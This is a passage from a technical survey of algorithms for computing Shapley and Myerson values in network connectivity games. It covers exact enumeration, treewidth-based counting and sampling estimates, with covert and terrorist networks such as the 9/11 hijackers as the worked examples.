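The largest exact calculation in the 2013 paper was for a network of 36 people involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 19 hijackers and some of their accomplices. The network has 401,963,129 connected coalitions, 0.59% of all possible coalitions. FasterSVCG processed them in 38 minutes on 16 processor cores, or about 176,000 coalitions a second across all cores. Each core worked on the coalitions from one starting player at a time. The number of coalitions can differ greatly between starting players, so some cores may have been idle for part of the run.

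The five highest-ranked people were not the same as in the network of 19 hijackers:

| Rank | 19 hijackers (Lindelauf and colleagues) | 36 people (FasterSVCG) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Abdul Aziz al-Omari | Zacarias Moussaoui |
| 2 | Hamza Alghamdi | Abdul Aziz al-Omari |
| 3 | Waleed Alshehri | Mohamed Atta |
| 4 | Hani Hanjour | Waleed Alshehri |
| 5 | Marwan al-Shehhi | Nawaf al-Hazmi |

Michalak and colleagues drew attention to Atta, the presumed ringleader, who moved from sixth place to third. That is a point in favour of using the larger network. Moussaoui's first place is harder to interpret, because US authorities had arrested him in August 2001 and he was still in custody on the day of the attacks. People score highly in the game for connecting others, and the network includes his contacts whether or not he could still use them.

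The 2013 paper reports 125 links for the network, but the 2014 paper and Skibski's thesis report 64 for what appears to be the same one. The 2014 paper also says that 0.6% of "all 6 billions" of coalitions are connected, but 36 people can form about 68.7 billion coalitions. The percentage matches the 2013 paper's count of connected coalitions, so the error is in the total.

The low percentage of connected coalitions also suggests that 64 is the right number of links. With 125 links, people would have about seven contacts on average, and someone with seven contacts has a 1 in 128 chance of having none of them in a random coalition. With 64 links, the average is between three and four contacts, and being cut off is roughly ten times as likely. A network with 125 links could still have this few connected coalitions if the links were very unevenly distributed.

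### Does a more sensitive ranking rank better?

In the same 2014 paper, Skibski and colleagues argued that the connectivity game is a poor way to rank terrorists. Lindelauf and colleagues had wanted the ranking to reflect both a person's position in the network and what the intelligence services know about that person. Skibski and colleagues claimed that the intelligence information hardly ever affects the result in a sparse network. In the 36-person network, a connected coalition has eight cut vertices on average, and each of them gets credit for the coalition's entire worth. These credits are so large that differences between people's weights have little effect.

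They tested this in two ways. The first test varied the formula for the worth of a connected coalition:

$$f(S)=|S|^{\alpha}\,|E(S)|^{\beta}\,\bigl(\text{average weight of members}\bigr)^{\gamma}\,\bigl(\text{average weight of links}\bigr)^{\delta}$$

Here |E(S)| is the number of links inside S. The exponents α and β were whole numbers from −2 to 2 with a sum of at least 0, and γ and δ were 1, 0 or −1. The six highest-ranked people under each formula differed from the top six of the simplest connectivity game in 15% of the tests, and by more than one person in only 2%.

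The second test kept the sum of the members' weights as a coalition's worth and randomly reassigned the weights among the 36 people. The top six changed in only 3% of 600 reshuffles, and then by just one person. When Skibski and colleagues repeated the tests with the Myerson value, the top six changed in more than 80% of the reshuffles, and on average only about 2.2 of the six remained. They concluded that the Myerson value is the better measure for terrorist networks.

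The results of the first test look different when the formulas are grouped by how fast worth grows with coalition size. In a sparse network, the number of links in a coalition is roughly proportional to its size, so its worth grows roughly as its size to the power α + β. The table gives the average number of people who stayed in the top six.

| α + β | Connectivity game | Myerson value |
| --- | --- | --- |
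| 0 | 4.9 to 6.0 | 0.0 to 1.1 |
| 1 | 5.9 to 6.0 | 1.1 to 4.2 |
| 2 or more | 5.9 to 6.0 | 4.3 to 5.0 |

The Myerson rankings change most in the first row, where all four exponents are 0 and every connected coalition is worth 1. Skibski and colleagues compared the rankings with those from a game in which every connected coalition is worth −1, so connecting two separate parts raises the total worth by 1. In the first row, connecting them lowers it by 1, which exactly reverses the ranking and puts the best-connected people last. This reversal does not count in the measure's favor, because no analyst looking for key people would choose a formula in which cooperation destroys worth. When worth grows at least as fast as the square of a coalition's size, the Myerson top six still varies more than the connectivity top six, but by only one or two people.

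A more serious problem with the reshuffling test is that its formula may ignore the network. If a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' weights, splitting the coalition into connected parts does not change the total, so the restricted game is the same as the original game and each player's Myerson value is that player's own weight. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 4 on the example network, the Myerson values are 1, 1, 1 and 4, and they would be the same without any links. If the Myerson test used this formula, as the paper's wording suggests, the ranking was a list of the weights, and reshuffling the weights only reshuffled the list. Two random groups of six out of 36 people have one person in common on average, so an overlap of 2.2 is not far from chance. Ties between people with equal weights could explain the difference.

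A ranking that ignored the network and used only personal weights would be as sensitive to those weights as possible, so sensitivity alone cannot show that one measure is better than another. In the same year, Husslage and colleagues said their own terrorist ranking had the advantage that small changes to links and weights barely affected it. The two views are partly compatible, because a good measure should change little when the data contain small errors but respond when an analyst replaces all the information about individuals. The connectivity game failed the second requirement on this network, so that part of the 2014 criticism is sound.

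However, the failure is partly due to the scale of the weights. Connectivity values rise in proportion to the weights, so sufficiently unequal weights always make a difference. In the example network, if every other player has a weight of 1, player 4 overtakes player 3 once its weight exceeds 6. Husslage and colleagues used weights from 1 to 4 for the hijackers. An analyst who trusts the personal information could use a wider range, although it is not clear how wide it should be.

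Another option is to measure position separately. Tarkowski and colleagues describe a 2003 centrality measure by Gómez and colleagues that subtracts a player's Shapley value without a network from the player's Myerson value. With squared sizes on the example network, the results are −1/3 for players 1 and 2, 4/3 for player 3 and −2/3 for player 4. When worth is the sum of weights, everyone scores 0, as they should, because the network makes no difference in that game. An analyst can then look at position and personal weight side by side instead of combining them in one formula.

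In 2016 Skibski, Rahwan and colleagues used axioms instead of tests to justify a measure of a node's role in connecting a network. They listed properties that such a measure should have and proved that exactly one index, Attachment Centrality, has them all. It is the Myerson value of a particular game. This argument is stronger than one based on sensitivity because a reader can accept or reject each property separately. But no axiom can establish whether a member of a covert group is important because of their role in connecting the network.

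### Networks with hostile links

In all of these games, two players without a link can still work together through others. But in politics, two parties may refuse to be in the same coalition, even if a third party gets on with both. *Signed Graph Games* (Skibski, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) therefore allows both friendly and hostile links. Its example is the Polish senate, where the ruling party won the most seats, 48%, but could not elect its candidate for speaker because no other party would support it.

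In a signed network, a coalition is feasible if friendly links connect its members and no two members have a hostile link. Suppose the link between players 1 and 2 in the example network is hostile. Then {1,2}, {1,2,3} and the coalition of all players are not feasible, leaving nine feasible coalitions.

Two axioms modelled on Myerson's determine the value. First, adding or removing a link, friendly or hostile, must change the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount. Second, if friendly and hostile links together connect a group that has no links to anyone outside, the group's payoffs must sum to its worth if it is feasible and to 0 if it is not. Myerson's uniqueness proof carries over almost unchanged, so exactly one value satisfies both axioms. It is the Shapley value of a game in which each coalition is split into the parts connected by links of either kind, and its worth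 is the sum of the worths of its feasible parts.

The formula is the same as before, with the sums now over feasible coalitions and with hostile contacts included among the neighbours. With squared sizes, the hostile link between players 1 and 2 has these effects:

| | No link 1–2 | Friendly link 1–2 | Hostile link 1–2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players 1 and 2, each | 10/3 | 11/3 | −7/4 |
| Player 3 | 6 | 16/3 | 23/12 |
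| Player 4 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 19/12 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Compared with having no link, the hostility lowers the values of players 1 and 2 by the same amount, 61/12 each, as the first axiom requires. The other two players' values also fall, because the whole group is now worth nothing.

The weak point of the model is that the four players share a total of 0, although players 1, 3 and 4 could earn 9 without player 2. Two players with a hostile link and no other contacts also share 0. If one could earn 4 alone and the other 2, the first axiom gives them 1 and −1. This may suit a dinner table, an image the paper uses, where one quarrel spoils the evening for everyone who knows the people involved. It suits parliaments less well, because parties that cannot stand each other often end up on opposite sides and some of them form a government anyway.

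The 2020 paper considers letting an infeasible group split into the feasible parts that earn the most. It rejects the idea because the resulting value would no longer be additive and because, in games where some groups do worse together than apart, a new hostile link could raise a coalition's worth by forcing it to split.

The algorithm is a small change to the 2014 method. When the search adds a player, it excludes everyone with a hostile link to that player, so it never builds an infeasible coalition. Its running time is proportional to the number of feasible coalitions multiplied by the number of players and friendly links. Listing all connected coalitions and discarding the infeasible ones would give the same values but could take far longer.

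The same program can also compute other averages of marginal contributions, including the Banzhaf index, under which a player is equally likely to join any coalition of the others. Only the weights change, and for the Banzhaf index they become simpler. Each of the other members and neighbours of S has to be on the right side, in or out, with probability 1/2, so S has weight

$$\frac{1}{2^{|S|+|N(S)|-1}}$$

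with a plus sign for its members and a minus sign for its neighbours. For player 4 on the original example network, with squared sizes, this gives 21/4 − 9/4 = 3, compared with a Myerson value of 10/3.

The paper also adapts the method to the Owen value, for players who belong to alliances formed in advance. To compute one player's value, the program merges each of the other alliances into a single node, because each can join a coalition with that player only as a whole. It then lists the feasible coalitions of the smaller network that contain the player or have the player as a neighbour. In the paper's example of seven players in three alliances, one player's value depends on only six coalitions.

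## Counting without listing on tree-like networks, 2009 to 2022

A star of 30 players has 536,870,941 connected coalitions, but counting them takes little work. A connected coalition of k players, where k is at least 2, consists of the hub and k − 1 of the 29 leaves, so the number of coalitions of that size is the number of ways to choose those leaves. There are also 30 coalitions of size 1. In the simplest connectivity game, the formula that turns these counts into values gives the hub 29/30 and each leaf 1/870.

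Other trees need only slightly more work. Once one player is chosen as the root, each player's P is the number of connected coalitions in which that player is the highest member. Each player directly below either stays out or joins with one of the coalitions in which they are highest, so P is the product of (1 + their P) over the players directly below. On the comb of 30 players, a chain of 15 with one extra contact each, P is 2 for the last player of the chain, then 6, 14, 30 and so on up the chain, with each value twice the previous one plus 2. These 15 values add up to 131,038. Adding the 15 coalitions that consist of a single contact gives 131,053, the length of the list in the earlier table.

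This works because a branch of a tree meets the rest of the network at a single player, so all that matters outside the branch is whether that player is in the coalition. On a network with cycles, several players may connect a branch to the rest, and a method must track all of them together.

### Bags and treewidth

A tree decomposition sorts the players into overlapping groups, called bags, and connects the bags to form a tree. It must meet three conditions:

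- Every player is in at least one bag.
- The two ends of every link are together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain any given player form a connected piece of the tree.

The example network can be decomposed into two connected bags, {1,2,3} and {3,4}. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1, here 2, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The example network has treewidth 2 because players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and players who are all linked must appear together in some bag. Subtracting 1 gives trees a treewidth of 1, since a tree can be decomposed into one two-player bag per link.

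Treewidth has little to do with the number of connected coalitions. The chain, the comb and the star all have treewidth 1, although with 30 players the star's list is more than a million times as long as the chain's. The ring and the ladder have treewidth 2. Only the network in which everyone is linked has both a long list and a high treewidth, 29. A hub can make the list much longer, but it raises the treewidth by at most 1, however many links it has, because it can be added to every bag.

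Because of the third condition, if two players are in different branches below a bag and neither is in the bag, every path between them goes through a member of that bag. In the example, player 4 can reach players 1 and 2 only through player 3, who is in both bags.

### Grouping partial coalitions

Van der Zanden and colleagues used this property to count connected coalitions without listing them. Their algorithm works through the tree from the outermost bags to a root. At each bag, it considers the partial coalitions that players in that bag and all bags below it can form.

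Of the players the algorithm has reached, only those in the bag can have links to players it has not reached yet. A partial coalition in several parts can therefore become connected only if every part still has a member in the bag. The algorithm keeps the partial coalitions in which every part has a member in the bag, the finished coalitions, which are connected and have no member left in the bag, and the empty coalition. It drops the rest.

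It then groups the partial coalitions by three things:

- which players in the bag are members,
- which of those members are already connected to each other,
- how many players the partial coalition has in total.

Everything in a group behaves the same way from then on, so the algorithm stores only the number of partial coalitions in it.

The second item matters as soon as there is a cycle. In the ring where players 1 and 4 are each linked to both 2 and 3, the bags are {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}. On player 2's side, {1,4} and {1,2,4} both contain the shared players 1 and 4, but {1,4} is in two parts and {1,2,4} is in one. Both become connected if player 3 joins, but only {1,2,4} is connected if player 3 stays out.

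### The four steps

The algorithm first rewrites the decomposition so that neighbouring bags differ by at most one player. Four kinds of step are then enough.

- Leaf: the bag has one player, who is either in or out. This gives two groups with one partial coalition each.
- Introduce: a player enters the bag. Every group produces one new group in which the player stays out and one in which the player joins, which merges all the parts the player has links to. Nobody can join a finished coalition, since the result would be in two parts for good.
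- Forget: a player leaves the bag. If the player was a member and the same part has another member in the bag, the group survives. If the player was the only member left in the bag, the coalition is finished. If the player's part has no other member in the bag but there are other parts, the group disappears.
- Join: two branches meet at identical bags. The algorithm pairs groups that have the same members in the bag, multiplies their counts, merges parts that either side connects, and adds the sizes, subtracting the shared members once.

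When several groups lead to the same new group, their counts add up.

For player 3 of the example network, the root is the bag {3}. One branch covers the triangle: it starts with {1}, introduces 2 and 3, and then forgets 1 and 2. The other branch starts with {4}, introduces 3, and then forgets 4. The branches join at {3}.

| Partial coalitions of size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
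| Triangle branch, player 3 in | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Triangle branch, player 3 out | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Link branch, player 3 in | – | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Link branch, player 3 out | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| After the join, player 3 in | – | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After the join, player 3 out | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three coalitions of size 3 that contain player 3, one combines the triangle {1,2,3} with player 3 alone (1 × 1), and the other two combine {1,3} or {2,3} with {3,4} (2 × 1). The last two rows are the counts used to compute player 3's value of 2/3 in the hardness section.

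The join needs a condition missing from the paper. If player 3 is not in the coalition, a non-empty coalition from one branch can be combined only with the empty coalition from the other. The printed rule multiplies all the pairs, so it would count {1,4}, {2,4} and {1,2,4} as connected, and player 3's value would come out as 1/4. Adding a single test for pairs with no member in the bag corrects this.

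For games in which a connected coalition is worth the sum of its members' weights, the algorithm also stores the total weight of the coalitions in each group. When a player joins each of the c partial coalitions in a group, the group's total weight rises by c times the player's weight. If player 4 has weight 4 and the others have weight 1, the connected coalitions with player 3 have total weights of 1, 9, 15 and 7 for sizes 1 to 4, and those without player 3 have total weights of 6 and 2 for sizes 1 and 2. Player 3's value is 4 − 2/3 = 10/3, as in the earlier table of weighted values.

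The method works only when worth can be built up in this way, because the members of a group would not be interchangeable if every coalition had an arbitrary worth. According to van der Zanden and colleagues, games that depend on the largest link weight in a coalition can be handled by recording that weight for each partial coalition. Lindelauf's first formula, which divides the number of links by their total weight, would require grouping partial coalitions by both numbers. The rule from the 2014 ranking of the hijackers, that a disconnected coalition is worth as much as its best connected part, takes even more computation. When worth is simply size, the method must record the size of every part under this rule, and the power of n in the running time then grows with the treewidth.

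### All players from one calculation

The counts at the root give only one player's value. To find player 4's value, the algorithm makes {4} the root. This reverses the steps between {3} and {4}, so introducing a player becomes forgetting one and vice versa, but the triangle branch doesn't change. Starting from that branch's table, the algorithm introduces player 4 and forgets player 3. There are 1, 1, 2 and 1 connected coalitions of sizes 1 to 4 that include player 4, and 3, 3 and 1 of sizes 1 to 3 that don't. Both sums in the formula are 3/4, so player 4's value is 0.

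For this to work from any root, the algorithm adds a copy of the bag above every join and a leaf bag for every player. It then stores each table once for each direction it can pass along the tree. Starting over for every player would take n times as long.

With n players and treewidth tw, the whole calculation takes time

$$2^{O(tw\,\log tw)}\; n^4\log n$$

The first factor comes from the number of ways to choose members from a bag and divide them into parts. A bag of 9 players allows 115,975 ways, and this number grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power tw. The other factors are polynomial in n. There are about n bags, and a join considers about n² pairs of sizes. Each pair requires a few multiplications of numbers with up to n binary digits, and each multiplication takes about n log n steps with a method from 2019.

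A problem with such a bound is fixed-parameter tractable, because the treewidth affects only the first factor and the power of n stays the same. The hardness result of Jerrum and Meeks makes it very unlikely that the size k of the coalitions to be counted can replace the treewidth as the parameter.

### From street gangs to 990 nodes

Van der Zanden and colleagues timed their program on five social networks, mostly covert ones, and on six artificial networks from a 2018 programming contest. If a network was disconnected, they used its largest component.

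| Network | Treewidth | Players | Links | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members of Italian gangs | 3 | 65 | 113 | 0.6 seconds |
| Montreal street gangs | 6 | 29 | 75 | 0.4 seconds |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 8 | 69 | 163 | 5.3 seconds |
| Drug users | 8 | 193 | 273 | 2 minutes |
| Islamic State members in Europe | 13 | 77 | 274 | 38.7 seconds |
| Contest network 5 | 5 | 201 | 253 | 31 seconds |
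| Contest network 12 | 5 | 572 | 662 | 29 minutes |
| Contest network 22 | 6 | 732 | 1,084 | 6.4 hours |
| Contest network 23 | 6 | 990 | 1,258 | 8.4 hours |
| Contest network 28 | 7 | 139 | 202 | 38 minutes |
| Contest network 70 | 10 | 106 | 399 | 50 seconds |

The third row is Krebs's full network of 69 people, which is far too large for brute force. The exact calculation is faster than an earlier estimate by sampling, which took five minutes. The times cover the values of all players in two games, the simplest connectivity game and the one with personal weights, though every weight was 1.

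They do not include the time to find the decomposition, so the 5.3 seconds cover only the calculation of the values afterwards. Finding a decomposition of the smallest possible width is NP-hard in general, but good programs exist, and a somewhat wider one also gives correct values, only more slowly.

Contest networks 5 and 12 have the same treewidth, but network 12 has 2.8 times as many players and took 56 times as long. That is close to the factor of about 66 expected if running time grows with the fourth power of the number of players. Treewidth predicts running time less reliably. Network 28 took 45 times as long as network 70, although its treewidth is 7 and network 70's is 10.

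A likely reason is that network 70 has far more links per player. Two linked members of a coalition can never be in different parts, so a bag with many links allows fewer combinations. Van der Zanden and colleagues explain in the 2023 journal version that the largest bag of the Islamic State network has 14 players who are all linked to each other. Such a bag allows 16,384 combinations, one for each subset, while 14 players without links among them would allow about 1.4 billion.

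The program could not handle the network around the Indonesian militant Noordin Top. It has 79 people, only slightly more than the Islamic State network, but its treewidth is at least 19, so some bag must have at least 20 players. A bag of 20 has between about a million combinations, if everyone in it is linked, and 475 trillion, if nobody is.

Social networks often contain large groups in which everyone knows everyone, which increase the treewidth. Van der Zanden and colleagues expect their method to suit covert organisations better, because having few links helps these organisations avoid detection. The networks in the table fit this expectation, but the Noordin Top network is an exception.

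### Links as players, and pairs as worth

Treewidth first entered this field through a game in which the links are the players. Aziz, Lashich and colleagues (2009) studied this game in *Spanning connectivity games*. A set of links is worth 1 if it connects all the nodes and 0 otherwise. On the example network, the sets worth 1 are the four that include link 3–4 and at least two sides of the triangle. Link 3–4 is indispensable in all four, and each side of the triangle is indispensable in two.

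These numbers are the links' Banzhaf values, which count the winning coalitions that would lose if a given player left. Aziz and colleagues proved that computing them is #P-complete in general but takes polynomial time on networks of bounded treewidth. Their method uses link reliability, the probability that the working links connect the network when each link works independently. Setting one link's probability to 1 and all the others to 1/2 gives the fraction of link sets containing that link that connect the network. The Banzhaf value can be calculated from this fraction and the total number of connecting sets.

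They left computing the Shapley value on networks of bounded treewidth as an open problem. They noted that a proof of hardness would give the first known game in which one of the Shapley and Myerson values is easy to compute and the other is hard.

Their tools appear to be enough to answer this question. Computing the reliability at m + 1 different probabilities, each applied to all m links, determines how many connecting sets there are of each size. Repeating this with link e removed, which cannot raise the treewidth, gives the number of sets that leave e out, and subtraction gives the number that include it. Weighting these counts as for players then gives the Shapley values. On the example network, link 3–4 gets 3/12 + 1/4 = 1/2, and each side of the triangle gets 2/12 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/6. The Shapley value is therefore also easy to compute on these networks, so the game is not an example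 of the kind Aziz and colleagues were looking for.

*Shapley Meets Tutte* (Loebl, 2026) also treats the links as the players, with the aim of dividing the income of a road or cable network among the owners of its parts. Its game starts from a value for each set of links, such as the probability that none of them fails, and multiplies each set's dividend by a factor that is larger for sets with more links and fewer connected parts. The resulting Shapley values are evaluations of a many-variable version of the Tutte polynomial, which summarises how a network is connected.

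*The Tractability of the Shapley Value over Bounded Treewidth Matching Games* (Greco, Lupia and Scarcello, 2017) again treats nodes as players. In a matching game, a coalition is worth the largest number of separate linked pairs its members can form. The full example network is worth 2, because 1 can pair with 2 and 3 with 4. The Shapley values are 1/2 for players 1 and 2, 2/3 for player 3 and 1/3 for player 4.

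A newcomer adds either 0 or 1 to such a worth. Greco and colleagues proved that the newcomer adds 0 exactly when the players can be paired up so that the newcomer is left over and no chain of swaps would free a partner for the newcomer. They expressed this condition in monadic second-order logic, a formal language for statements about sets of nodes and links. By a known theorem, the coalitions that satisfy such a statement can be counted in polynomial time on networks of bounded treewidth, and general-purpose software does the counting.

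The approach is flexible but slow. One network of 30 players and treewidth 3 took eight or nine minutes. Van der Zanden and colleagues compare this time with their own, but the two programs solve different problems, and theirs is specialized. The exponent of n in the 2017 bound may also grow with the treewidth. The same researchers, Greco, Lupia and Scarcello, ask in *Coalitional games induced by matching problems* (2020) whether a fixed-parameter algorithm exists for matching games.

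The 2020 article also shows how much simplifying the problem first can help. The team wanted to divide credit for publications among researchers at La Sapienza, a university in Rome. The largest connected group had 685 researchers, 1,352 publications and a treewidth of 47, which is far too high for any method of this kind. The team split the problem into one network per quality level and simplified each network before counting. Computing the exact values took about 19 minutes, compared with about 160 hours for an earlier sampling method.

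### The Myerson value

One published treewidth method for the Myerson value comes from matching games, where the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. Two players without a path between them never form a pair, so a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of its connected parts. Myerson's restriction therefore leaves the game unchanged. Greco and colleagues point this out and also cite earlier work on weighted voting games under Myerson's restriction on networks of bounded treewidth.

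For other games, the best exact algorithm in 2020 was still the one by Skibski and colleagues that visits every connected coalition, according to *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020). There seems to be no published treewidth algorithm for games in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size. The one below is a new derivation.

The formula for the Myerson value over connected coalitions weights each coalition by its size and its number of neighbours. If worth depends only on size, computing player i's value only requires counting, for each size and number of neighbours, the connected coalitions that include i and those that have i as a neighbour. To get these counts, the counting method must also mark each player in the bag who is outside the partial coalition but linked to one of its members, and keep a running total of the neighbours who have already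 left the bag.

When a new player joins the coalition, the algorithm now marks every outsider in the bag who is linked to that player. A new player who stays out is marked if they are linked to a member in the bag. When a marked outsider leaves the bag, the running total rises by 1. Where two branches meet, an outsider is marked if either branch marked them, and the algorithm adds the two running totals. No neighbour is counted twice, because a player who has left the bag belongs to only one of the two branches.

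With player 3 at the root, this gives seven groups on the example network. The worths below are squared sizes.

| Player 3 is | Size | Neighbours | Coalitions | Weight of each | Worth of each | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a member | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| a member | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 4 | 1 |
| a member | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 9 | 9/4 |
| a member | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
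| a neighbour | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1/6 | 1 | −1/3 |
| a neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| a neighbour | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 4 | −4/3 |

The products add up to 16/3, player 3's Myerson value.

The marks multiply the number of combinations for a bag of 9 players by about five, from 115,975 to 562,595. The first factor in the running time keeps the same form. The neighbour totals take longer to combine, because a join now has to pair them as well as the sizes, which raises n⁴ log n to n⁶ log n. For the network of 69 people, the extra factor of 69² would increase the running time from 5.3 seconds to seven hours if nothing else changed. The true factor could be smaller, since most branches contain only a few players, or larger because of the marks.

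### Can the exponent shrink?

Van der Zanden and colleagues ended by asking whether the first factor could be reduced from 2^O(tw log tw) to 2^O(tw). Such a reduction is possible for some related problems, such as counting the round trips that visit every node once, even though they also involve connectivity.

If the factor that depends on treewidth were improved to 2^O(tw), the method would never be much worse than listing, because its running time would be at most a polynomial in n and the number of connected coalitions, C. The present bound does not quite guarantee this. The argument relies on the fact that a network with C connected coalitions has treewidth at most 2 log₂ C, which can be shown by grouping players into layers by their distance from any one player. Each player in a layer can join or stay out of a coalition that contains everyone nearer, so a layer has at most log₂ C players,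 and pairs of successive layers can serve as bags.

The answer is almost certainly no, based on results about sets of links that connect all the nodes. *Tight bounds for counting colorings and connected edge sets parameterized by cutwidth* (2021) proves that if there is essentially no faster way to test whether long logical formulas can be satisfied than trying every assignment, then no algorithm can count these sets in time 2^O(tw) times a polynomial. Mannens and Nederlof (2023), in *A Fine-Grained Classification of the Complexity of Evaluating the Tutte Polynomial*, reached a matching conclusion from a weaker assumption. Counting these sets takes time 2^O(tw log tw), and under either assumption the logarithm cannot be removed. Counting sets of links without cycles takes only 64^tw times a polynomial.

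Neither paper mentions connected coalitions, but the 2013 hardness proof extends the result to them, because neither half of the proof has to raise the treewidth. The first half, which turns links into players, leaves the treewidth unchanged if each extra node has only one link, and the isolated players in the second half do not affect it. The networks all have polynomial size. An algorithm that computed the Shapley values of the simplest connectivity game in time 2^O(tw) times a polynomial would therefore also count the link sets fast enough to contradict the result.

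This limits the worst case over all networks of a given treewidth, but gains may still be possible on particular ones. Van der Zanden and colleagues suggest considering the links inside a decomposition's bags as well as its width when choosing one, since bags whose members are mostly linked to each other allow far fewer combinations. A 2015 master's thesis at Utrecht had tried this for Steiner trees, the networks of lowest total weight that connect a given set of nodes.

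## Approximating the values, 2009 to 2026

The network around Noordin Top is too complex for the counting method, and many social networks are even more complex. For these networks, it is more practical to estimate the values. A player's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which players can arrive, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate.

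### Sampling orders of arrival

Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random samples in 1960 to estimate voting power in the US electoral college. Most later work starts from Castro, Gómez and Tejada, who proposed sampling in 2009 for games of any kind. Their algorithm draws m random orders of the players and averages what each player adds on joining those before it. Each order requires the worths of only n coalitions, where n is the number of players, because the worth after one player joins is the starting point for the next. The contributions in each order add up to the worth of all the players together, so the estimates do too.

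In the simplest connectivity game on the example network, player 4 adds 1 in a quarter of all orders, subtracts 1 in another quarter and changes nothing in the rest. The variance of a single order is 1/2, so the average of m orders typically misses the true value of 0 by about 0.71/√m, or 0.07 after 100 orders and 0.007 after 10,000. Each further decimal place requires 100 times as many orders, but this number does not depend on the number of coalitions, so sampling still works with 69 players.

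Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, turns this into a guarantee. If a player's contributions all lie in an interval of length r, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

In the simplest connectivity game r is 2, so about 74,000 orders are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. This error is absolute, unlike the relative error in the counting scheme of Jerrum and Meeks. An error of 0.01 is small for Samudra, whose value in the Bali network is 0.871, but too large to separate Muklas at 0.036 from Azahari at 0.034. Separating them would take more than seven million orders, although the network has only 131,072 coalitions.

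### Drawing coalitions instead

The 2013 paper by Michalak and colleagues contains a second algorithm for connectivity games, which samples coalitions. Each draw picks a size k from 0 to n, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. If the coalition is disconnected, the algorithm skips it. If it is connected, the algorithm updates every player's total with the same credits and deductions as the exact algorithm FasterSVCG, but weights them by (n + 1)/k for members and (n + 1)/(n − k) for outsiders. At the end it divides each total by the number of draws, including those that gave disconnected coalitions.

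The weights are right if each coalition counts on average exactly as much as in Shapley's formula. The chance of drawing a particular coalition of size k is 1/(n + 1) times k!(n − k)!/n!. For members and outsiders this gives

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{n!}\cdot\frac{n+1}{k}=\frac{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}{n!},\qquad \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{n!}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n-k}=\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$$

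which are the weights of the exact algorithm. The estimator is therefore unbiased: its long-run average is the true value.

Drawing only connected coalitions, all with the same probability, would avoid discarding most draws, but Michalak and colleagues warn in a footnote that it would bias the result. On the example network, four of the 12 connected coalitions are single players, so a uniform draw would produce a single player a third of the time instead of a fifth. With the weights above, the estimates in the simplest game would converge to the wrong values however long the program ran.

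| Player | True value | Long-run average with uniform draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2, each | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1 | 1.285 |

Other weights would remove the bias, but they depend on the number of connected coalitions, which is #P-hard to compute.

A single draw is noisier than a whole order, with a variance of 1.74 against 0.5 for player 4. But a draw requires one connectivity test and an order requires n, so with four players the two methods are about equally accurate for the same work. The noise of a draw grows at most logarithmically with the number of players, so single draws should have the advantage on larger networks.

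In tests on the network of 36 people behind the attacks of 11 September, the method's largest error for any person after 4 seconds was 0.029% of the worth of the whole group, compared with more than 0.2% for sampling random orders. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, sampling random orders would have needed almost 50 times as long to be as accurate.

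The other headline figure is that the estimator took 0.25 seconds on networks of 24 nodes, where the exact algorithm took 72. But the exact algorithm computed all 24 values, while the estimator only had to rank the top five nodes with at most one swapped pair, 75% of the time. Michalak and colleagues argue that this is what an analyst looking for key people needs. When they required a ranking without errors, the estimator was still about 6 times as fast as the exact algorithm with 15 nodes, 26 times with 20 and 174 times with 25.

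### Structured sampling and the network of 69

A small sample of random orders may never put some player last, which is often where a player matters most. *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value* removes this source of error by placing every player in every position equally often. For player i, the algorithm splits its random orders into equal groups, one for each position. It swaps i with whoever is first in the first group, with whoever is second in the second group, and so on. It then averages i's contributions over the altered orders and repeats this for the next player, starting again from the original orders.

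With four orders on the example network, player 4 arrives once in each position. Arriving first always adds 1 and arriving last always adds 0, so chance affects only what player 4 adds in the two middle positions. The typical error falls from 0.35 to 0.17.

The method's developers tested it on 50 random games with 100 players. They gave 100 randomly chosen coalitions in each game random whole-number dividends, which made the exact values easy to compute. With 5,000 orders, the average error was 16% of a player's value for ordinary sampling and 11% for structured sampling. When they varied the number of players, still using 5,000 orders, the errors were 4% and 3% with 10 players, and 13% and 9% with 100. Overall, they reported that structured sampling reduced the error by almost 30%.

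This gain is smaller than it looks. Ordinary sampling needs about twice as many orders to reduce the error by 30%. But it gets n contributions from n worths, while structured sampling uses different orders for each player and so needs nearly two worths for each contribution. If computing worths takes most of the time, a program that reuses them can draw twice as many ordinary orders in the same time, which cancels the advantage. The structured estimates also no longer add up to the worth of the whole group.

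The application was Krebs's full network of 69 people, in the simplest connectivity game. About 10,000 orders took five minutes.

| Rank | Person | Estimated value | Lead over the next person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mohamed Atta | 0.1137 | 0.0026 |
| 2 | Essid Sami Ben Khemais | 0.1111 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | Hani Hanjour | 0.1107 | 0.0037 |
| 4 | Djamal Beghal | 0.1070 | 0.0001 |
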